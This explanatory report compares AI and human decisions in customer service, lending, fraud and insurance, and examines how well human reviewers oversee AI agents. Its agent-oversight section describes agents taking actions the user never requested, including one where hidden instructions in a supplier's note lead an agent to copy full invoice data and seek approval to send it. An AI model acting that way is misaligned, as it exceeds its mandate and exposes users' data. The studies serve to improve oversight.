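Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs. The case is evidence of poor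 planning rather than of errors by the bot, which may well have taken 2,000 calls a week while the total rose for other reasons.

In early 2026 Airbnb said that its AI system resolved a third of its support tickets in North America, a figure that Best Practice AI's *How is AI being deployed in customer service* repeats. This is hard to compare with Klarna's two-thirds, because Airbnb counted tickets resolved and Klarna counted chats handled. Neither figure measures how often the outcome was correct.

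How much work a company gives to AI also depends on which requests it considers suitable. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes an August 2024 experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Taobao sent fewer than 10% of chats to the AI and the rest straight to staff. Employees monitored the AI's chats and took over when software raised an alert or they saw a conversation going wrong. For 17 days, 302 randomly selected workers used this arrangement while 345 others handled every chat themselves, and the two groups dealt with 680,676 chats in all. An AI that handles only the easiest tenth of requests should have a high success rate, but that rate would not show how well it would handle the rest.

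Customers want to be able to reach a person when the AI fails. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 87% considered access to a person essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. Respondents were becoming more comfortable with AI but objected when it kept them from reaching an employee.

### How do human staff compare?

An agent's score of 80% is hard to judge without a comparable human figure, because human staff also forget steps, misread policies and give refunds they shouldn't. Yao and colleagues and Shi and colleagues don't report how trained staff would score on their tasks. Before the banking test began, reviewers worked through at least one correct solution to every task. This shows that a person can do the tasks, but not how often an employee would succeed with a customer waiting, or whether they would succeed eight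 times in a row.

Klarna's comparison of satisfaction scores is only partly useful here, because a customer may be satisfied with a refund they weren't entitled to. A fair comparison would give AI agents and human workers the same requests and check the results against the same policy. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a trial scheduled to run from 28 March to 31 October 2026, comes close to this design. Students play customers with scripted problems, and either an AI agent or a human worker tries to help them.

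A bank could run a similar comparison on its own past cases, using perhaps 500 closed requests. Experienced staff would agree on the correct outcome of each, and then the agent and employees who had not seen the requests would each handle them. If the bank counted unfinished requests and broken rules separately, it might find that the agent leaves more requests unfinished than employees do but wrongly gives away less money, or the reverse.

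## How do automated credit, fraud and insurance decisions compare with human ones?

Lenders have compared software with trained staff on real customers. One American car lender randomly assigned about two million loan applications to either its underwriters, the employees who decide on loans, or a program. The program's loans earned more and defaulted less often, but its borrowers paid higher interest. There is less evidence on fraud blocks, where people are too slow to make the first decision, and on insurance claims, where the best-known dispute has not yet gone to trial.

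### How an automated loan decision works

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes the usual process for car loans in the United States. The applicant states their income, housing costs and other details. The lender gets a report from a credit bureau, a company that records how people have borrowed and repaid. The report normally includes a general credit score, and lenders also calculate their own score from the bureau's data. A program combines the scores with figures such as the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the car's value), then approves the application, refuses it or sends it to a credit analyst.

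The analyst gets applications whose terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or whose data are incomplete or inconsistent, for example because a Social Security number doesn't match the address. The analyst can't see everything that went into the program's recommendation, and judges the application afresh under the lender's guidelines. Approval may come with conditions, such as a larger deposit or a cheaper car.

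American mortgage lenders use a more cautious design. They check many applications with programs from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Khoei explains that these programs either accept a loan or refer it for manual review, so only a person can reject it.

A lender that automates both answers has to choose its cut-offs. Suppose a bank earns £1,000 from a loan that the customer repays and loses £4,000 on one that defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, lending pays on average when

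(1 − *p*) × £1,000 > *p* × £4,000

which is true whenever *p* is below 20%. An applicant with a 2% or a 70% risk is an easy case. Near 20% the score is little help, and a person who finds out more about the applicant may improve the decision.

### What wider automatic bands change

Suppose 1,000 people apply for this loan and their scores put them in five bands. All the figures are invented.

| Risk band | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
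|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 400 | 392 | 8 |
| Low | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Middle | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| High | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Very high | 200 | 60 | 140 |

Staff correctly judge 80% of the applicants they see, both among those who would repay and among those who would default, and each file costs £30 in staff time. Refusing somebody who would have repaid costs the bank £1,000 in lost profit.

| Which bands the bank automates | Files for staff | Loans that default | Wrong refusals | Cost to the bank |
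|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves very low, refuses very high | 400 | 22 | 126 | £226,000 |
| Also approves low | 200 | 30 | 88 | £214,000 |
| Also refuses high | 100 | 22 | 136 | £227,000 |
| Also approves middle, so staff see nothing | 0 | 38 | 120 | £272,000 |

Automating the low-risk band halves the workload and saves money, because staff would wrongly refuse 38 good customers there while stopping eight bad loans. Automating refusals in the high-risk band halves the workload again but costs £13,000 more overall, because staff would have identified 48 of the 60 people in that band who would have repaid. Removing staff altogether is the most expensive option, even though it saves their time.

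The best arrangement depends on how accurate the staff are. In the high-risk band, they are worth their cost only if they judge more than about 74% of cases correctly. The figures also leave out the harm that wrong refusals do to applicants. Including it would strengthen the case for having staff review doubtful refusals.

### The car loan experiment

Lenders usually give software the easy applications and staff the hard ones, so comparing the results of the two is misleading. One of the ten largest American car lenders avoided this problem after it introduced an automated system in 2013. It kept its human underwriters and gave each application an equal chance of going to them or to the program. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the results. The applications came from about 4,000 car dealerships in 40 states and led to some 140,000 loans.

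The program was much simpler than a language model. Underwriters used written guidelines to place borrowers in risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, while the program estimated default risk with a regression. The loans were risky, with an average interest rate of about 19% and a default rate of about 23%.

Loans approved by people earned a profit of 26.4% on the money lent, and the program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The program's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

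The lender clearly gained, while the result for its borrowers was more mixed. They paid 0.44 percentage points more interest under the program, or about $44 a year for every $10,000 owed. But fewer of them defaulted, and defaulting can mean losing the car. The experiment doesn't show whether the program was fairer to the people it refused.

Underwriters' pay explains part of the difference. In a discussion of Jansen and colleagues' study, also titled *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters received an average of $41 per contract, as well as quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed. Dealers offer each loan to several lenders, so an underwriter who quotes a low rate is more likely to win it. The lender charged more for risky loans above 125% of the car's value, which gave underwriters a reason to favour risky borrowers just below that line. The study found that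 human-approved loans just below the line had lower interest rates and riskier borrowers, while the program's loans in that range were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years. A lender might therefore get some of the same improvement by changing how it pays underwriters.

The other explanation is that people struggle with complicated cases. Humans and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human results worsened as loans became riskier and more complex. This weakens the case for the usual practice of sending difficult applications to staff, who may fall short of a threshold like the 74% above on those cases. But Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier for underwriters to manipulate. If they are, pay might explain some of the decline too.

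Indarte also points out that the data don't include the characteristics of rejected applicants, which would help confirm that the assignment was random. The results may not apply to small-business loans, where a lender relies more on information that is hard to put in a database.

### What happened in the pandemic

The experiment took place in stable economic conditions. Khoei studied what happened to automated decisions when conditions changed suddenly, using loans from Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies between 2018 and 2022. At certain credit scores, the chance that software would decide the loan jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points. Borrowers just above and below such a score are otherwise similar, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of automation.

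Before COVID-19, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three. The three-year estimate looks too large, since only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted in that time. It applies only to borrowers near the cut-off whose treatment depended on which side they fell, and such estimates can be unstable. In a broader and more believable comparison, three-year default rates rose 2.6 points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both automated and human decisions, mainly among borrowers with low incomes or poor credit scores.

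Khoei attributes the gap to models trained on earlier data, which kept lending as before. Underwriters could make smaller, shorter loans to allow for likely layoffs and for credit scores that government support had temporarily raised. The gap narrowed later, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models with new data.

When the models failed, lenders with underwriters on staff moved only about 2.6% of loans from software to people, because the underwriters were already busy and new ones take time to train. A bank that wants people as a fallback therefore has to employ enough of them in normal times, when they may look like an unnecessary expense.

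### Do automated decisions treat people more equally?

In 2023 American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional loans to buy a home, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to figures in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Such a gap can arise without anyone considering race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds that minority applicants have lower credit scores and borrow more relative to the value of the home, and that automated systems that don't use race also approve them less often. Risk factors explain most of the difference in refusals. The remaining gap is one or two percentage points, and part of it may reflect risks the researchers could not see.

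*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority applicants have less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even when they deal with the same loan officer. Where lenders use automated underwriting, the gap in access is smaller but the gap in cost is slightly larger. This is a correlation, so other differences between lenders may explain it.

At one online lender, however, Black borrowers appear to have received relatively favourable terms. If a lender demanded more from Black borrowers than from others, it should earn more on their loans. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) finds that this lender earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The calculation uses only loans the company made, so it can't show how each rejected applicant would have fared.

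### Language models as loan officers

Language models bring a different risk, because nobody trained them specifically to predict repayment and they can pick up associations from ordinary text. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, using 1,000 real mortgage applications. They made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

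The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap rose to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. On an average-sized loan, a Black borrower with a low score would pay roughly $35,000 more in interest over 30 years. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

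Adding an instruction to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the difference in interest rates to 0.14 points. Bowen and colleagues also found a much smaller approval gap, of 1.3 points, when only the applicant's name suggested their race.

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and the researchers didn't expect lenders to use a general-purpose model in this way. But later work doesn't show that the problem has gone. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no gap in approvals when otherwise identical applications carried names associated with Black or white people, but the models still contained biased associations internally.

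Agarwal and colleagues changed the applicant's neighbourhood rather than the name. They took 8,373 mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, keeping the finances the same but moving the applicant to a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same city region. They then gave both versions to four small open models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the matched versions from mostly white areas. Mistral-7B's decisions differed little between the two versions, but when it refused both, it tended to give more reasons for refusing the one from the minority area.

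Instructions against bias didn't reliably help here, and sometimes made the gap larger. A bank therefore can't assume that wording that worked for one model will work for another, or that a test using names will reveal bias about neighbourhoods. The models were small, and the test used only applications that a real lender had refused, so the gaps may be a different size in a bank's own system.

### The Earnest settlement

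Conventional scoring models can also produce unequal results, as Massachusetts alleged in its case against Earnest, a student loan company. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the allegations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). No court ruled on whether they were true.

One allegation concerned the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a college default. Earnest's model used this figure, so an applicant could get worse terms because of how other people from the same college had repaid. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that applies to everybody harms one group more.

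Another concerned a "knockout rule", which rejects applicants before their credit is assessed. According to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, Earnest allegedly used one to reject everybody without at least a green card, the American permit for permanent residence. Earnest agreed to stop using both the rule and the college figure.

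The state alleged that people contributed to the problem too. It said Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions, let staff override the models without proper controls, and not tested the models for disparate impact. If that was right, replacing the software with the same staff would not have fixed the problem, because the software had partly learned from their decisions.

### Fraud blocks

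A bank has only milliseconds to decide on a card payment, so the realistic alternative to an automatic decision is to let the payment through and investigate later. The bank's model compares details such as the amount, shop and location with the customer's usual behaviour.

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate model can stop more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly stops 0.2% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, the model stops 800 fraudulent ones and 1,998 genuine ones, so 71% of its blocks are false alarms. It could stop no more than about 343 genuine payments, or one in 2,900, if only three blocks in ten were to be mistaken, as in the earlier illustration of card blocks.

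These figures are invented, and a bank's real ones depend on how much fraud it is willing to miss. If it lowers the threshold for blocking a payment, it will stop more fraud but also block more legitimate payments. Complaints are a poor measure of these mistaken blocks, because many customers confirm the payment in the app or use another card without complaining. A better measure is the share of blocked payments that customers later confirm were their own.

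Banks can learn about these mistakes quickly, because the customer usually knows at once whether they made the payment, and their answer can help improve the model. Lenders can't find out as quickly whether a lending decision was right.

A customer may be able to clear a mistaken card block by tapping their phone, but a frozen account is much more serious. They may be unable to get their wages or pay their rent and bills. Unfreezing the account restores access to the money but doesn't undo a missed rent payment or a landlord's loss of trust. If the bank suspects money laundering, it may also be unable to explain the delay.

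The harm from a freeze therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose three freezes in ten are mistaken and each mistaken one costs the customer £40 a day. Each day of waiting then costs customers an average of £12 per frozen account. A £10 review would be worthwhile if it ended the mistaken freezes one day sooner without releasing money to criminals. A firm can let software freeze an account immediately without letting it keep the account frozen for weeks.

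### The nH Predict case

The most prominent dispute in insurance is about whether software or doctors made the decisions. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, the plaintiffs say that the company and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny cover for care after a hospital stay, in breach of the insurance terms. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the case as a putative class action, meaning that the plaintiffs want to represent other customers but the court has not yet approved this.

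On 13 February 2025 the judge allowed some of the claims to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The surviving claims depend on a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in the trade publication Becker's. UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs, but the court refused in September 2025.

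In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about the program and how it handles claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action. By August the two sides were arguing about damages. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs seek to recover part of the premiums they paid and argue that UnitedHealth raised its defence to this claim too late.

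None of these rulings establishes that nH Predict made the decisions or that its predictions were wrong, but the case shows why an insurer needs records of what its staff did. If a program predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing home and a doctor ends cover on day 14, the paperwork may look the same whether the doctor examined the case or simply followed the prediction.

### Consistency and repeated errors

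Supporters of automation argue that consistency makes decisions fairer and safer. A program doesn't earn commission, and it treats identical applicants the same way, whereas a human decision can depend on how strict the underwriter is. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a study of business loans, finds that managers often changed the ratings produced by a scorecard, mostly for medium-risk loans. Simple programs could reproduce more than 95% of the managers' final ratings. Managers did adjust for differences between industries that the scorecard handled badly, but some of their changes were idiosyncratic.

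Automated decisions are also easier to test. Agarwal and colleagues collected 267,936 responses from their four models, changing only the neighbourhood and the instructions. A loan officer would notice being tested this way. If the lender finds a fault in a model, one update can correct it for every future applicant.

Critics reply that a model is also consistent in its errors, so one bad variable affects every applicant, whereas a prejudiced underwriter affects only the applicants they handle. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 3% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly refuse only about 27 good applicants in a million. If they use the same model and data, the figure could be 30,000, because an applicant wrongly refused by one lender would also be refused by the other two.

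Models can also miss what is unusual about a person. Khoei gives the example of a past bankruptcy, which can stay on an American credit report for seven to ten years. An automatic cut-off may reject the applicant before an analyst has a chance to notice that their finances are now strong. The car loan experiment is a reason not to assume that people handle such cases well on average, but they may still help in some of them.

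Much of this disagreement is about whether the lender can find its errors. If a model refuses everybody in a risk band, the lender never sees which of them would have repaid, so new data can't correct the model. The lender could find out by approving a small random sample of them. In the high-risk band above, 100 such loans would lose £160,000 on 40 defaults and earn £60,000 on the rest, a net cost of £100,000. Smaller loans would reduce that cost. The lender might learn that its 40% default estimate is right for most of the band but far too high for recent immigrants with short credit histories.

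## Does human approval reduce the risk?

Human approval reduces risk only when the reviewer stops errors that would otherwise take effect. In two experiments published in 2026, people who had to approve an AI agent's actions let through many that they should have stopped, 40% in one experiment and 55% in the other. Such reviewers still prevent some harm, but much less than a bank would expect if it assumed they catch almost everything. How well they do depends heavily on how much time they have and what the approval request shows them.

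### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the task and the less they know about what is happening at any moment, so they are less prepared to step in when they are needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. A clerk who has approved an agent's correct refunds for months has little reason to open the refund policy, and may have forgotten its exceptions by the time the agent makes a mistake.

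A more accurate AI system can lead to more errors overall if the people checking it become less careful. Suppose an AI agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and an alert clerk catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of refunds go out wrong. If a new version gets only 2% wrong but the clerk relaxes and catches 40% of the errors, the figure rises to 1.2%. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people make less effort as the AI improves. An experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs supported the model.

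Kandikatla and Radeljić report a broader objection from the American policy researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them, and that such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms. Oversight can also shift the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe the danger of a "moral crumple zone", in which the people around an AI system take the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In a bank, the log would record which officer clicked "approve", but it might not record that the officer had 500 other cases that day.

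A reviewer who catches only some errors is still better than none, so Green's objection depends on whether the bank would have launched the agent without one. Suppose an agent gets 50 in every 10,000 payments wrong, which the bank considers too risky. The bank adds a reviewer, assumes that this will cut the errors by 90%, to 5 in 10,000, and launches the agent. If the reviewer actually catches only 40% of the errors, 30 payments in 10,000 go wrong, six times as many as the bank accepted. Green proposes moving from human oversight to "institutional oversight". This could mean that a bank has to show that its reviewers catch enough errors before it relies on them.

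### Do professionals correct a biased system?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes, and in the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would work or repay well. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" systems left out both characteristics.

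In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking acted as employers or lenders and chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw recommendations from a fair system, and a third saw recommendations from a generic system. The researchers told the group with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

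The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair systems than the generic ones, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a system put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

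The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by a fair system showed no such preference, and those advised by a generic one discriminated against women. The generic systems also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair ones did not reduce bias based on nationality. Overseers can reject a lot of good advice and still adopt some of a system's bias, so a bank whose officers often overrule its lending model cannot assume that they are overruling the model's mistakes.

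In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

The experiment used strangers, a game and a few euros, so it may not predict how a loan officer treats a real applicant. In a field experiment in college admissions, however, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found that arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions made little difference to experts' decisions (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). A bank should therefore measure automation bias in its own staff rather than assume it.

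### When human judgement improves the result

People can improve on a model's recommendations when they have information it lacks. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that let their business customers pay later. All of them used a credit-scoring service whose model recommended how much credit to give each customer. In December 2018 the service gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer.

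The companies with the slider departed further from the model but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults than the other companies. The improvement was concentrated among private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider led to worse payment records. Orders grew 68% more at the companies with the slider, so some of them may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales.

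Two months is a short time to judge credit, and the other companies could also depart from the model to some extent. But the suppliers had dealt with their customers and knew things about them, whereas in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same facts. A credit officer who talks to a loan applicant is more like the suppliers, while a clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a payment can do little more than read it carefully.

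More recent work on small-business loans supports this explanation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information, which is hard to put in a database. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms, or when their interests differed from the lender's.

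Human involvement also affects whether customers follow advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality. Customers were more likely to follow this advice than advice from AI alone, especially on riskier decisions, and ended up better off. Their greater willingness to follow it would hurt them if the banker approved bad advice without reading it.

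### How well do people check AI agents?

Unlike someone judging a loan applicant, a person approving an agent's action has to work out what the agent is about to do and whether anyone asked for it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

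People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that had not been requested. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each of the 18 approval requests. Some of their approvals may have been deliberate, since 88% of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, they still approved about a third of the unrequested actions.

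*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) covers actions that are harder to judge. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

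Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers gave them one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
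| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing reviewers more information clearly helped. Arranging it around the action's effect may have helped further, but the plausible range for that extra benefit includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either of the two fullest displays.

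People who miss an error may not realise that their check was poor. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent that wrote software, sometimes with defects that caused no visible failure. Those who missed these defects were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks that couldn't reveal them. A bank clerk might likewise confirm that a refund goes to the right account without asking whether the customer is entitled to it.

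The experiments also made errors far more common than they would be in a bank. Suppose 3 of the 600 payments a clerk reviews in a day are wrong, and the clerk rejects requests at the rates in the table. The clerk would stop an average of 1.4 wrong payments and 50 correct ones with the short description, and 2.3 wrong payments and 85 correct ones with the fullest and best-arranged display. A real clerk would soon notice that nearly every rejection was a mistake and start to reject fewer payments, which would let more of the wrong ones through too.

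### How approval becomes a formality

Workload pushes reviewers in the same direction. A clerk who must make 600 approvals in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, or 42 after an hour of breaks. Both are longer than the median decision time with any of Hossain and colleagues' displays. But their volunteers made 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, and the clerk would make 50 times as many. The volunteers also had everything they needed on the screen. If checking a new payee takes three minutes because the clerk has to read an invoice or phone the customer, one person can check only 160 payments a day, and the bank needs almost four people to check 600.

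If the bank employs only one clerk, that clerk has to check less to keep up. Users of AI agents on their own computers often stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved users who had switched on automatic approval. Some did so to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the files.

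A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an agent deserves more autonomy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a bank removes the approval step because its staff approved 99.9% of an agent's refunds, it may be relying on approvals that staff gave without checking the refunds.

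This is why Hsu and colleagues would move an agent whose reviewers approve reflexively from T2 (a person approves every material action) to T3 (a person steps in when asked). The bank then has to show that the handover works, including that the agent accurately recognises when to ask for help and that a person quickly takes competent control.

An agent reclassified in this way may be more dangerous than one designed for T3. Developers build a T3 agent to ask for help when it is unsure, but they may not have given a T2 agent that ability because they expected a person to check every step. The bank may therefore need to modify the agent as well as reclassify it.

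### Reading the approval log

Hsu and colleagues suggest several signs of genuine review: how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen names the account or record the action will affect. Each can mislead when used alone.

The bank should look at the full distribution of review times, not just the average. A clerk who approves nine requests in three seconds each and spends seven and a half minutes on the tenth averages about 48 seconds, the same as a clerk who spends 48 seconds on every request. The uneven pattern may even be better if the tenth request is the risky one. Edits are useful evidence of review for letters and case notes, which a careful reader usually wants to change, but less useful for payments, which have little to edit.

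The number of rejections is hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals were wrong. If the agent gets 0.5% of its payments wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects only three out of 600. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and never rejects a correct payment has about a 12% chance of rejecting nothing in a day of 600 payments. A week without a rejection would be much more suspicious, but only if the bank knows that the error rate is still 0.5%, because an improved agent may have made no errors that week.

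### Testing whether reviewers are paying attention

A bank can avoid this problem by creating errors itself. In the test that Hsu and colleagues propose, the bank occasionally inserts a clearly wrong proposal, such as a refund to the wrong customer. Software blocks the proposal from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves it. Because the bank knows how many it inserted, it can calculate the share that the reviewer caught.

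The bank needs a fair number of tests. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20 errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The review of loan refusals in the earlier illustration is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about 56% of the errors, so the bank could not tell from this result whether to keep it. If the reviewer catches 140 out of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. Running 200 tests would take about 33 working days at six a day among 600 real payments.

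Testing may also make the reviewer more alert, because they see more errors. If three real payments a day are wrong, adding six test errors triples the number they encounter. If so, the bank should expect the catch rate to fall when it stops testing. The inserted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A payment to the wrong name is obvious, whereas a payment to a fraudster who has deceived the customer may look normal.

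Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which patterns in an approval log show careful review, or whether these tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. A clerk who fears losing a bonus over a missed test would probably start rejecting anything unfamiliar, and customers would wait longer for correct payments.

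### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

The most direct remedy for an overloaded reviewer is to send them fewer cases. If software selects 120 of the 600 payments, the clerk has four minutes for each. Suppose the clerk catches 40% of errors at 48 seconds per payment and 70% at four minutes. A clerk who reviews all 600 then stops, on average, 1.2 of the day's three wrong payments. A clerk who reviews 120 does better only if the selection contains more than 57% of the wrong payments. If it contains 80% of them, the clerk stops about 1.7. A random selection would contain 20%, and the clerk would stop only 0.4.

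The value of human review depends on how well the bank can predict which cases the AI gets wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. A bank choosing between two agents should compare how much review each one needs as well as how often each is right.

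Choosing the right actions for people to review doesn't guarantee that they will review them well. For one group in Yan's experiment, a language model screened the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Although these participants had fewer decisions to make, they blocked only 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the participants who reviewed all 18.

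A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, and had personally approved 90% of those that went ahead. A bank would do better to decide some cases in advance, for example by prohibiting an agent from changing a payee's details, than to set every rule to "ask".

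### Showing the reasons

Seeing an algorithm's reasons can help reviewers choose which recommendations to overrule. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment on loans by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan evaluators who could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation did not overrule it much more often than the others, but they were better at picking the cases where it was wrong, particularly when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Collaboration between evaluators and the algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, but too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

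Explanations don't always have this effect. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic affected the grade, yet the generic systems still shifted their choices. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the researchers' earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

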